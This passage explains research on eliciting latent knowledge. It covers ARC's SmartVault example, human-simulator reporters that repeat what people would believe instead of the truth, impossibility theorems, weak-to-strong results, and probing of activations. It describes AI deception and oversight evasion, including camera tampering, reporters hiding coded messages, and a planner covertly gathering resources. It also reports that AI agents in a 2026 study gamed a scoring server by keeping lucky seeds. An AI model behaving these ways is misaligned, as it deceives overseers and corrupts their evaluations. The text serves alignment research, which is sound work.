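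Developers could also use fewer labels. A random sample of 100 of the 10,000 labels has about an 89% chance of containing none of the 12 mistakes. If a reporter could learn from so few, developers could check each one very carefully. But the usual way to learn from few examples is to reuse parts of the predictor, and those parts may include its model of people. ARC also expects the translator to need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where translation is complicated.

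The last proposal is to find the harmful training labels. Developers would collect questions on which the two reporters disagree, then calculate which labels push the answers to those questions most strongly towards the simulator's. If 12 labels stand out, people can re-examine or discard them. This could take much less work than achieving an error rate of one in a billion, the level ARC mentions for a training set of a billion labels.

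At best, all of these proposals make the two reporters score equally well again. If training already had some tendency to find the translator, a few label errors would not prevent it from doing so, and the proposals would increase the number of errors it could tolerate. Without that tendency, even 10,000 perfect labels would not favor the translator, because both reporters would get a perfect score.

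### Ontology mismatch

The translator was easy to describe in the example because the predictor had a variable for what is at each point in space. A real predictor may represent the vault in terms that don't correspond to human concepts at all. This problem is called *ontology mismatch*, where an ontology is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world.

A predictor might describe the room as fields that change from moment to moment, with no objects in it. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking such a system whether a chair is the same one the owner sat on a minute ago. It should answer yes if nobody has touched the chair, even though nothing in its own description stays the same. If someone has swapped the chair for a lookalike, it should not explain the matching appearance by saying that nothing has happened to the chair. The translator therefore has to do more than recognize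 a chair from the fields. It also has to distinguish an object that persists from a copy chosen to match it, and the same distinction matters when a diamond might have been swapped for a good fake.

ARC gives a more precise example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell, but the imagined people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. From these counts they have learned to recognise a few kinds of object, such as a group of five live cells that moves diagonally.

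The translator for this world has to contain the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, while the human simulator needs only the people's rules about how objects behave. If the objects were a thousand times larger, the patterns would take about a thousand times as much space to write down, but the rules would grow more slowly. For large enough objects, the translator is more complicated than the simulator, so if training generally tends to produce simple reporters, it would produce the simulator.

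A predictor could also work at a higher level of abstraction than people do. It might forecast what a society will do from patterns in how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. It's then unclear whether the predictor knows the answer to a question about one person, since ARC's list requires some feature of the calculation to track that answer.

Christiano and colleagues worry most about predictors whose internal workings follow no abstraction that a person would recognise. They note that researchers can already identify some structures in large language models, but not many others. Those models may mostly use human concepts that nobody has located yet, or some of their computation may have no short explanation.

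The mismatch makes the translator hard to specify, because nobody can write down $f$ without knowing what the predictor's variables mean. It also makes the translator hard to find by search, because a candidate for $f$ that gives the right answers on easy cases could be the real translation, an elaborate version of the simulator, or a rule that happens to work on ordinary nights. People can't label the cases that would distinguish these candidates. ARC could not say how much of the remaining difficulty this accounts for, and thought it might be 50% or 5%.

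### A proof that correct labels are not enough

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument about the two reporters into theorems. They use *causal influence diagrams*, which are Bayes nets with added nodes for an AI's decisions and rewards. They represent a change in circumstances, such as a jammed wind gauge or a new kind of burglary, as a change in the probabilities of some variables. They write $\sigma$ for one set of circumstances and $\mathcal S$ for all those available in training.

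Let $Y$ be the variable that the question asks about, $D$ the AI's answer and $x$ everything the AI observes when it answers. The answer is *truthful* if $D=Y$. It is *honest* if it is the AI's own best guess,

$$D=\arg\max_y P_A(Y=y\mid x),$$

where $P_A$ is the AI's own model of the world. The two can differ. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes make an honest call that is wrong. But if the observations always settle the answer, a sufficiently capable AI's best guesses are always right, so its honest answers are the truthful ones. This uses an earlier result by two of the co-authors, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, that an AI which performs nearly optimally under every change of circumstances must have learned a nearly correct causal model.

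That would make rewarding true answers a good way to train for honesty, if somebody could always recognise them. In practice, the reward comes from an evaluator, whose verdict on the right answer is $E$. The AI earns 1 if $D=E$ and 0 otherwise. Given what the AI observes, the most likely truth and the most likely verdict are

$$y^*_\sigma(x)=\arg\max_y P_\sigma(Y=y\mid x),\qquad e^*_\sigma(x)=\arg\max_y P_\sigma(E=y\mid x).$$

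An *evaluation simulator* is an AI that always answers $e^*$. It generalizes the human simulator, since the evaluator does not have to be a person.

The first theorem concerns evaluators who make predictable mistakes. If $e^*_\sigma(x)\neq y^*_\sigma(x)$ for some $\sigma$ in $\mathcal S$, every AI that earns the highest possible reward in training gives the evaluator's answer in that case, and is therefore dishonest. This follows because the reward depends only on matching $E$, so the best answer is $e^*$, while a capable AI's model is accurate enough that it believes $y^*$.

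In the example with 10,000 labels, this is the simulator's advantage of 12. But the theorem applies only to AIs that earn the maximum reward, and a real training run might stop at 9,988. The proof also covers only circumstances that occur in training, so a reporter could copy the 12 mistakes and still translate correctly everywhere else.

The second theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training:

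$$e^*_\sigma=y^*_\sigma\ \text{ for all }\sigma\in\mathcal S,\qquad e^*_{\tilde\sigma}\neq y^*_{\tilde\sigma}\ \text{ for some }\tilde\sigma\notin\mathcal S.$$

If the training strategy also treats all AIs that perform optimally in training equally, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI.

The proof compares a goal that gives the AI a point for answering $y^*$ with one that gives it a point for matching $E$. Throughout training, the same answers are best for both goals, so an AI that always pursues the second goal also performs optimally in training by the standard of the first. An indifferent strategy may therefore return this AI. Under $\tilde\sigma$ it answers $e^*$, which is no longer the answer most likely to be true.

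The proof is sound, but its conclusion follows almost immediately from the definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it could return either, which means it could return the wrong one. The theorem gives no probability for this, so it would hold even if gradient descent found the honest reporter 999 times out of 1,000. If a developer could show that training favours honest reporters, their strategy wouldn't be indifferent and the theorem wouldn't apply. It also doesn't apply to strategies that use more than the AI's behaviour, such as penalties on how the reporter computes its answers or probes that read its internal activations.

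The title therefore claims more than the theorems establish. Christiano had put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the second theorem should not lower that estimate much, since the ARC report had already concluded that labels alone would not be enough. Friedl and colleagues add an exact statement of which training strategies that conclusion covers.

They also assume that the AI and its developers share the same variables, which sets ontology mismatch aside. They note that without this assumption, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be to a question about something with no counterpart in the AI's model. Their questions concern only the values of variables, not causes. The first theorem also requires, among other technical conditions, that the AI's answer affect nothing in its environment except its reward. A SmartVault breaks this condition if the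 owner uses the answers to decide which plan to run.

Their definition of honesty also doesn't require the AI to report probabilities, which the owner needs to choose between plans. Under this definition, an AI can honestly answer yes whether it thinks the diamond has a 51% or a 99.9% chance of being safe.

### Evidence from weak supervision

The theorems leave open what training will find, so experiments have to settle how often it finds something better than its labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to measure this. They replaced the human labeller with a small language model and used its labels, errors included, to train a much larger one. In ARC's method, by contrast, the labels are correct but cover only easy cases. In both methods, the developers hope that the stronger model will use what it already knows instead of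 copying its supervisor's limits.

The measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor}},$$

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Suppose people judge 60% of difficult vault plans correctly, and a reporter trained on the true answers would judge 95% correctly. A reporter that scores 77.5% has a PGR of 0.5. As EleutherAI, a research group, points out, a student that perfectly imitates its supervisor, flaws included, has a PGR of 0. The human simulator is such a student.

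In OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues found that strong models consistently did better than the weaker models that supervised them. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. Adding a training term that rewarded confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. They also reported that the strong model was right even on hard problems where the weak one had failed. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and no method worked well on every kind of task.

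Two theoretical papers from 2025 gave reasons for caution. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* studied a mathematical model in which training on weak labels does not produce a *consistent* estimate, meaning one that approaches the right answer as the amount of data grows, so more labels from the same supervisor would not remove the error. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proved that the student can outperform its teacher under certain assumptions, but also concluded that the student will start to fit the teacher's mistakes if it trains for too long. This is a practical reason to stop training at 9,988 matching labels, though developers might not be able to tell when they had reached that point.

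The highest figure comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The copies proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The AI agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

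| Study | Task | Method | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Language tasks | Plain training on weak labels | about 0.5 |
| Burns and colleagues | Language tasks | With a reward for confidence | nearly 0.8 |
| Wen and colleagues | Chat preferences | Best method tuned by people | 0.23 |
| Wen and colleagues | Chat preferences | Best method found by AI agents | 0.97 |

The two studies used different models and tasks, so the table doesn't show steady progress from 0.5 to 0.97. It is fair to compare 0.23 with 0.97, and that rise shows that a poor result from the standard methods doesn't mean the strong model lacks the knowledge.

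Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on other tasks. The best one also worked for judging mathematical answers and computer programs. The other worked for mathematics but failed on programs, because it relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse for programs. The programming test is the closest of these to ARC's proposal, because the training problems were easy to medium and one of the two test sets contained only harder ones. But it is limited evidence about easy-to-hard generalisation, because a weak model produced the training labels, which were not reliably correct.

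They also tried a third method with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system. It estimates when the weak supervisor is likely to be wrong, then combines the supervisor's label with the strong model's own judgment. The method had a PGR of 0.78 in the small experiments, but with Claude Sonnet 4 it improved the score by only half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the strong model's judgments poorly, because they asked only for a one-token choice between two answers.

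Several differences make the SmartVault harder than these experiments. Burns and colleagues warn that a large language model may not already represent a small model's mistakes, which would make them hard to imitate. Future models will probably represent human judgement very well, and imitation will then be easier for training to find. They also note that their models had learned from text written by people who could do the tasks. A predictor that learns about an unknown electrical effect from sensor data alone has no human description of it to learn from.

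PGR is also based on average accuracy, so a high PGR doesn't rule out failure on tampering, which may be rare. Suppose a supervisor judges 70% of 10,000 plans correctly and the ceiling is 90%. A student with a PGR of 0.97 judges 89.4% correctly, making only 60 more mistakes than it would at the ceiling. If 50 of the plans tamper with the camera, the 60 extra mistakes could include all 50.

The agents in the 2026 study could also submit predictions as often as they liked to a server, which used the correct answers to calculate their PGR and returned it each time. They used some of this feedback to game the test, for example by trying different random seeds and keeping the one that happened to score best. The SmartVault's owner could run the same kind of search on plans that people understand, but has no correct answers for scoring a reporter on plans that people don't understand.

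## Labels and penalties meant to favour honest answers

The translator and the human simulator can both match every label the owner collects. To get the translator reliably, developers need either labels that distinguish the two or a training rule that depends on more than the answers. ARC examined both options in 2021, then offered prizes for ideas it had missed.

### The builder and the breaker

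Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a *builder* and a *breaker*. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a world in which the strategy might fail, including how the predictor works internally and how people reason when they answer questions. The builder says which reporter the strategy should find in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could find instead. The builder can reply that the breaker's world contradicts itself, or that training would find the good reporter after all. If the reply holds up, the breaker needs a new case; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

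Both players can speak loosely as long as they could fill in the details on request. The breaker's case must also be a clear failure. For example, the breaker can use a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, but not one who replaces its atoms one by one over many years, because people could disagree about whether the original diamond is still there.

Under the *worst-case standard*, ARC rejects a method as soon as the breaker finds one plausible case in which it fails, whether or not that failure is likely. In *My research methodology*, Christiano applies this standard to systems that plan for whatever people will rate highly. He imagines a planner that covertly gathers resources and uses them to stage a fiction that looks better than any real future. He thinks this kind of failure is fairly likely eventually but far from certain. He keeps looking for another algorithm because he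 can't find a contradiction between the story and what he knows about the world.

The rule is this strict mainly because a method that works on AI systems of human ability might stop working soon afterwards. If progress is fast, developers might have little warning and no time to invent a replacement. The rule also speeds up research, because two people can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. They can also study failures that existing models are too weak to show.

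An obvious objection is that the rule rejects methods that would work in practice. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges that the situations in its counterexamples may never come up. Suppose a method produces an honest reporter for 95 of every 100 predictors that developers might realistically train. The rule rejects it just as it rejects a method that always fails, although the owner of a single vault might be glad to have it. The owner's view should change if the same method has to work for 20 generations of increasingly capable systems. If the outcomes are independent, the method has only a 36% chance of working for all 20.

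The standard is therefore useful for deciding what to research next, but not for choosing among existing methods. Christiano and colleagues seem to agree, because their advice for someone who had to act immediately includes many of the methods they reject.

### Labels from people who know more

Labels could separate the two reporters if they covered cases that would fool a person watching the video. The labeller has to know the truth in those cases, so the obvious choice is whoever set them up. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted operator work the vault's locks and motors by hand, try to fool other people, and then label what happened.

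Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around 9. An observer who sees the video and the commands thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer therefore disagrees with the operator's label, while the translator agrees with it if the predictor understood the trick.

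The breaker replies with a more thorough simulator, which works out what a person would conclude after checking all 100 weaknesses. It finds weakness 9 and matches the label. It misses a trick only when the predictor also misses it, and then the translator is wrong too, so no label favours the translator over the simulator. But the thorough simulator would still miss a plan that uses physics no person knows. An operator could have found such a plan only by accident and would have been as surprised as the observer, so copying the operator's judgement does not protect against it.

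AI helpers could teach the operator more, but the predictor may still learn things that they can't discover on a similar budget. *Imitative generalisation* tries to close that gap by giving people the results of a machine search. The search covers possible changes to a person's picture of the world. A model learns how a person with AI help would predict the videos after accepting each change, and the search keeps the change that leads to the best predictions. It also counts against a change if people find it improbable. With $c$ for a change and $o_i$ for the recorded videos, this amounts to choosing

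$$c^*=\arg\max_c\Big[\log P_{\text{human}}(c)+\sum_i \log P_{\text{human}}(o_i\mid c)\Big].$$

A person who adopts $c^*$ can operate the vault and label the results using an understanding that may match the predictor's. Ideally, adopting $c^*$ adds a theory of transistors to the person's understanding without changing their concepts of "diamond" and "robber".

Ontology mismatch is the counterexample. The change that predicts best may replace a person's whole picture of the world with one that contains no diamonds. That person can then forecast the video but can't say whether the diamond is safe. The change might also keep the word "diamond" but alter what it refers to, which is worse if nobody notices.

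The penalty for improbable changes offers little protection when there is a lot of video. A change that people give a one-in-a-million chance loses about 14 points once. If it improves the prediction of each video by 0.001 points, it makes up that loss after about 14,000 videos.

ARC suspects that better data alone can't solve the problem, and that training has to take account of the reporter's structure as well as its answers.

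### What a penalty adds to training

Developers can do this by adding a second term to the quantity that training minimises. In the notation used earlier for the reporter's answers and the labels, training now looks for

$$\min_\phi\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(r_\phi(q_i,z_i),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\,\Omega_i(\phi)\Big],$$

where $\Omega_i$ measures some suspicious feature of the reporter and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. If the labels contain no errors, both reporters score equally well on the first term, so training that fully minimises the sum picks the one with the smaller $\Omega$.

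Christiano and colleagues consider five versions. In the table, $\theta$ stands for the predictor's adjustable numbers, and $C(\phi,\theta)$ for how implausible a person finds the reporter's answers when the reporter is attached to predictor $\theta$.

| What the penalty targets | What $\Omega$ contains |
|---|---|
| Complexity | $\lVert\phi\rVert^2$, the sum of the squares of the reporter's adjustable numbers |
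| Computation time | The time the reporter takes to answer |
| Dependence on late steps | The time to answer starting from the random inputs to the prediction, so that any later result has to be recomputed |
| Working with many predictors | $L(\theta)-\min_{\theta'}L(\theta')+\lVert\phi\rVert^2$, with $L(\theta)=C(\phi,\theta)+\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ |
| Inconsistency across inputs | How implausible a person finds the pattern of answers over many inputs |

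A complexity penalty might favour the translator because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think the world works, while the translator only has to map each human concept to its counterpart in the predictor. The translator's advantage should be larger when the reporter answers a single question, since the translator then needs only a few concepts but the simulator still needs most of its model.

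The breaker makes the predictor bigger, which lengthens the translator just as larger objects did in the Game of Life. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million numbers to write down, and the translator takes 1 million for a small predictor. If the translator grows in proportion to the predictor, the simulator gets the smaller penalty once the predictor is more than ten times larger. Something like this could happen if the predictor described people in terms of molecules, then atoms, then fields, since each layer would make the translator longer. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is unrealistic, but they think translation could already be quite complex for existing networks.

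A penalty on computation time has the same problem, because a translator that has to read a large part of a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables will be slow. But the builder has a better reply here, because the translator can reuse the predictor's inferences and the simulator can't. A bigger predictor might therefore increase the translator's speed advantage over the simulator.

That reply works only if the training questions require the simulator to make hard inferences. Some inferences are hard for everyone, though. If the video shows an encrypted message, neither reporter can work out the original text, so a question about it doesn't separate them. Developers would need questions that are easy for anyone who knows what happened but very slow to answer by human reasoning from the video. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that somebody will find such questions, and considered this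 approach more hopeful than the ideas they had examined earlier.

### The robber who tampers first

The penalty on late steps uses the order in which the predictor computes events. Suppose it simulates a night at the vault in 1,000 steps. A thief takes the diamond at step 400 and puts up a screen, which tears at step 700. The translator can answer at step 400 that the diamond is gone. The simulator has to answer as a person would after seeing the whole video, so it also needs the later steps that determine whether the screen tears. If training penalises a reporter for every step of the prediction it relies on, the translator gets a smaller penalty.

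Training must also penalize the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, a reporter could read only the initial inputs, which carries no penalty, and redo the whole prediction itself.

The breaker imagines a more careful robber. At step 100, before he goes near the diamond, he tampers with the camera so that it will show the diamond in place for the rest of the night. He is skilled enough that no person will find a clue, and he will take the diamond only if he can do it unnoticed. At step 100, the predictor hasn't yet computed whether he will take it, but it can already predict that the owner won't believe the diamond is gone.

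A reporter that tries to stop as early as possible answers "yes" as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be safe or the owner will believe that it is. On this night, it stops at step 100 and reports that the diamond is safe. The translator could not have given the correct answer before step 400, when the robber takes the diamond.

The shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy in training, because people's beliefs about the diamond are correct in all the training cases. The penalty therefore favours the reporter with the shortcut if it saves time on even some of those cases. On a quiet night, for example, it might be clear early on that nothing will look wrong to the owner, while confirming that every lock holds takes much longer.

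The vault itself, rather than a robber, could also disable the camera. If an action sequence did this first, the reporter would answer "yes" whatever happened next, so a planner that relied on the reporter would have a reason to choose that sequence.

### Other predictors and other inputs

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might tell whether there is a diamond in the room by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, a rule that would produce nonsense with a different predictor. The simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it would give sensible answers with almost any predictor. The fourth penalty uses this difference by searching for a simpler predictor that would work equally well with the same reporter.

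Suppose, with invented figures, that the real predictor has a complexity of 100, the translator 40 and the simulator 20, and that both reporters give plausible answers. The simplest predictor that works with the simulator has a complexity of only 10, so the simulator's penalty is (100 − 10) + 20 = 110. The translator contains so much information about its predictor that the simplest one that works with it has a complexity of 95. Its penalty is (100 − 95) + 40 = 45, so the formula favours the translator even though it is more complex than the simulator.

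A bad reporter could try to avoid the penalty by memorising the real predictor and deliberately giving nonsensical answers with any other. If the predictor has a complexity of 100, the memorised copy would make the reporter more complex than the translator, which has a complexity of 40. But if the predictor's complexity is only 15, the simulator plus a memorised copy has a complexity of 35. A predictor this simple to describe can still need an enormous amount of computation, for example if it applies a few physical laws to a huge number of atoms. The breaker can therefore defeat this penalty with the same kind of predictor that defeats the penalties on complexity and time.

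This counterexample has a weakness, because a predictor must also represent what is in the room at the start, including people and their psychology, and that has no short description. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough to make the penalty work, but they consider the question open.

The fifth penalty compares answers across many inputs, in the hope that false answers will be inconsistent with each other. For example, a person might notice that on two nights with nearly identical actions and videos, the reporter mentions tampering only on the night when it is visible.

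A statistical version can catch subtler errors. Suppose some plans repeatedly access one location in the vault's memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt the camera, so it gives these plans a 49% chance of tampering and an independent 1% chance of protecting the diamond. The video will look good about half the time. People can see the memory accesses but don't know what they do, so they would put both chances at 1%.

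The simulator has to explain many good-looking videos using beliefs under which such videos should be rare. It assigns equal probability to tampering and real protection, so it reports each in about 25% of cases. It almost never reports both together, because either one is enough to explain a good-looking video. If the two were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. The translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, real protection in 1% and both in about 0.5%, which is the rate expected under independence. A penalty for unexplained negative correlation between the two reports would therefore favour the translator.

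The breaker proposes a reporter that starts from the simulator's answers, looks for correlations that a person would find suspicious and adjusts the answers to remove them. To adjust them in the right direction, it has to know where people's expectations about the video are wrong. Running the full predictor many times would take a lot of computation, but a model only slightly better than the human one might reveal the same errors. If that model is twice the size of the human one and the predictor is a trillion times its size, using the model to cheat would take little computation by comparison. Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from conclusive, and think that some consistency check might still let an honest reporter use much less computation than a dishonest one.

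### Combining methods that fail alone

If Christiano and colleagues had to handle a powerful AI immediately, they would train many reporters with different penalties and different data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter flagged tampering. A reporter that flags tampering when no person would is probably not simulating a person, so its warning deserves attention even if none of the others flag it.

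Suppose each of ten reporters has a 30% chance of being honest. If these chances are independent, at least one will be honest about 97% of the time. They probably aren't independent, because a predictor that is hard for one reporter to translate is hard for all ten. If each reporter wrongly objects to 5% of good plans, independently of the others, and the owner rejects any plan that draws an objection, the owner loses about 40% of the good plans. The argument for acting on a single warning also no longer holds if developers train reporters to raise alarms or to differ from one another.

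Christiano and colleagues think this combination could plausibly work when the reporter only has to translate the predictor's knowledge. They expect it to fail for a large enough predictor that runs a learning or planning process inside its calculations, because that process may have its own knowledge, which the reporter also has to extract.

### The 2022 prize

In January 2022, ARC offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for new strategies. An entry could win without solving the problem, as long as it survived every counterexample ARC had already published. This was demanding because a single imagined world could include all of the published difficulties at once. In that world, the predictor could be arbitrarily large and still have a short description. Simulating a person could take little compute, and it could be clear what people would believe before it was clear what was true. The worst tampering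 could have nothing recognisable in common with clumsy tampering, and no later event would reveal it. Entrants could also argue that some of these features were impossible or couldn't occur together.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the judges evaluated 30 proposals in the first round and awarded $70,000 to eight people. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that the contest received 197 proposals in all. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. Most entries used approaches that ARC had also considered. ARC may have already covered the promising ideas, or the entrants may have thought along similar lines because they all started from ARC's report.

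One popular proposal was to reward reporters for being sensitive to what actually happens. For example, two nights might produce identical videos even though the diamond is safe on one and a thief has hacked the camera and taken it on the other. The translator gives different answers on the two nights and the simulator gives the same answer, so rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's state should favour the translator. But a bad reporter can use that state as a source of random numbers. If a person who saw the video would give the diamond a 90% chance of being safe, the reporter can say "no" on a random tenth of such nights, so that its answers vary with the predictor's state but reveal nothing about the theft. ARC had already published this counterexample, so the best entries of this kind received only honourable mentions.

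More prize winners chose a refinement of this idea than any other approach. They would reward the reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal activations. Random answers would be of little use, but answers containing a code could help a great deal. For example, "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond remains safe" mean the same thing to the owner but could send different signals to the second AI. Limiting the reporter to a few fixed answers and checking them for consistency removes the simplest codes. The reporter could still hide messages in claims that the video neither confirms nor contradicts, such as claims about the dark side of the Moon. If tampering is possible, the reporter could even use the claim that it has occurred as part of the code.

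Other entrants proposed penalising any reporter that is easy to turn into a predictor of human behaviour, because a simulator contains a model of human reasoning and should be easy to adapt in this way. The breaker scrambles the simulator's program so that it gives the same answers but can't easily be adapted to anything else. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, the scrambled simulator can still be simpler than the translator.

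Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed penalising abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen in one second and halves the time on each new attempt, until the tenth screen goes up between two frames of the video. The tenth theft is almost the same event as the ninth. The translator's answer is "stolen" both times, but the simulator's answer switches to "safe". However, it is hard to define a small change in the world using the predictor's internal state. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the state but may completely change the facts it describes.

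Several entries restricted how much of the predictor's state the reporter could see. If the reporter chooses what to look at, the restriction fails when a robber tampers first, because a few variables may determine what the owner will believe before they determine what is true. If developers choose in advance, they may leave out information the translator needs, since a predictor might store the same kind of fact in a different place each time.

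A related proposal compresses the state so that it can still be used to answer questions but no longer reveals what the video will show. In principle, the most efficient compression could use human simulation. But the simplest way to do that requires listing every possible world, and ARC wasn't sure this counterexample was feasible.

Abram Demski's proposal tests whether the reporter's answers stay consistent when one of them changes. Developers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that flips one answer, rerun the later steps of the prediction, and ask a person whether the other answers still make sense. For instance, if the reporter now says the diamond is gone, it should no longer say that the scale under the pedestal shows the diamond's weight. A bad reporter can still pass by reserving one part of the state as a signal. The smallest change that flips the answer is then a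 change to that signal, which the reporter uses to identify the hypothetical case and answer as a person would about it.

The proposal closest to ordinary practice trains a series of reporters alongside increasingly capable predictors. Translation may be the easiest method for the simplest predictor, and each later reporter would need only a small update. ARC connects this with a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. The counterexample is a predictor that adopts a new way of representing the world. Even if the new representation has little influence at first, the reporter suddenly has to learn a second translation, and simulating a person may be easier. The reporter could then translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate a person for the rest. Researchers could check this counterexample experimentally by looking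 for sudden changes of this kind in networks as they train.

ARC also considered a predictor that hands part of its work to a second AI, which reasons in human terms. An honest description of the vault would let the second AI do useful work. But the predictor could get more useful work from the second AI by describing an imaginary computer in the corner of the vault whose output determines what happens next. The second AI would then work out that output, which could be the result of any calculation the predictor needed.

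The random reporter is the more damaging counterexample. It requires almost no special assumptions, so rewarding sensitivity alone is a poor choice in practice too. The counterexample to compression requires an efficient shortcut that may not exist. Both ideas fail the worst-case standard, but a vault owner should try compression first.

### The odds in 2021 and since

Alongside his estimate of about 50% for a worst-case solution, Christiano gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year. His co-authors held different views, and the ARC report gives no figures for them. The team had become more hopeful as they worked. At first, they thought the core difficulty was finding any training rule that favoured the translator. By publication, several rules did so in the simplest cases, and the team was no longer sure there was a fundamental obstacle.

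The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent account by a researcher there who speaks only for himself, gives no new odds. His plan centres on using a model's structure to estimate how often it will behave catastrophically. Mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's later attempt to tell whether an output looks good for the right reasons, is an optional part of that plan. He writes that nobody has managed to state the hope behind it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that work on it is mostly on hold, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

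The scrambled program from the prize contest has become a more general concern. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no practical analysis of its code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's numbers could hide its workings this way, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC now plans to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it forms.

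The impossibility theorems of Friedl and colleagues don't rule out penalties of this kind. The lack of a solution so far is some evidence that none exists, but how much depends on how likely researchers were to find one. Someone who started out 50% confident that a solution exists should now be at about 33% if they thought the work since 2021 had an even chance of finding it, and at about 47% if they thought it had one chance in ten.

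## Reading what the model knows from its internal activations

Researchers can measure how well inspecting a finished network works on existing networks, even though it may be hopeless in the worst case. Most of their tests use language models, because people can easily check a model's answers about capital cities or sums. A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It updates these numbers in a series of steps called *layers*, then uses the final ones to predict the next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*.

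### How a probe works

A *probe* is a small classifier that tries to read a fact from the activations. To train one to detect truth, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false. They run each statement through the model and record the activations $h$ at one layer, for example at the last token. They then choose weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

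is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The model itself doesn't change. To use the probe on a new statement, they record the activations at the same layer and position and calculate $p$.

Suppose there were only two activations instead of thousands, and training produced weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and an offset of −0.5. A statement with activations 2 and −1 would score 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, so the probe would rate the statement as probably true. A simpler kind of probe needs no fitting, because its weights are the average activations for true statements minus the average activations for false ones.

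The probe reads the model's internal activations and never receives the text. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) compare probing to using a brain scan to tell whether a person believes a claim.

In the SmartVault, a probe would be a very small reporter. Developers would label quiet nights and obvious burglaries, then fit the probe to the predictor's internal state. The probe would have only a few thousand weights, too few to model human reasoning, so it couldn't compute on its own what a person would conclude from the video. But if the predictor already represents what people will believe, the probe could read that instead of the truth.

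### Contrast-consistent search

A reporter trained on labels with predictable mistakes can learn to repeat them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that uses no labels. The method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

For each yes-no question, CCS creates one text that answers "yes" and another that answers "no", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average "yes" activations from those of every "yes" text, and does the same for the "no" texts. Without this step, a probe could simply detect which of the two words was in the text. CCS then fits a probe that gives the two texts probabilities $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ of being true, and minimises

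$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(p_i^+-(1-p_i^-)\big)^2+\min(p_i^+,p_i^-)^2\Big].$$

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 50%, so the second part penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

Burns and colleagues averaged the results of five models on ten sets of questions. The models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after an adjustment that made each of the two answers equally common. CCS reached 71.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the CCS probe's scale means "true", so the researchers used whichever end gave the higher accuracy.

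They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This didn't affect most of the models, but it lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that activations can contain a better answer than the one a model gives.

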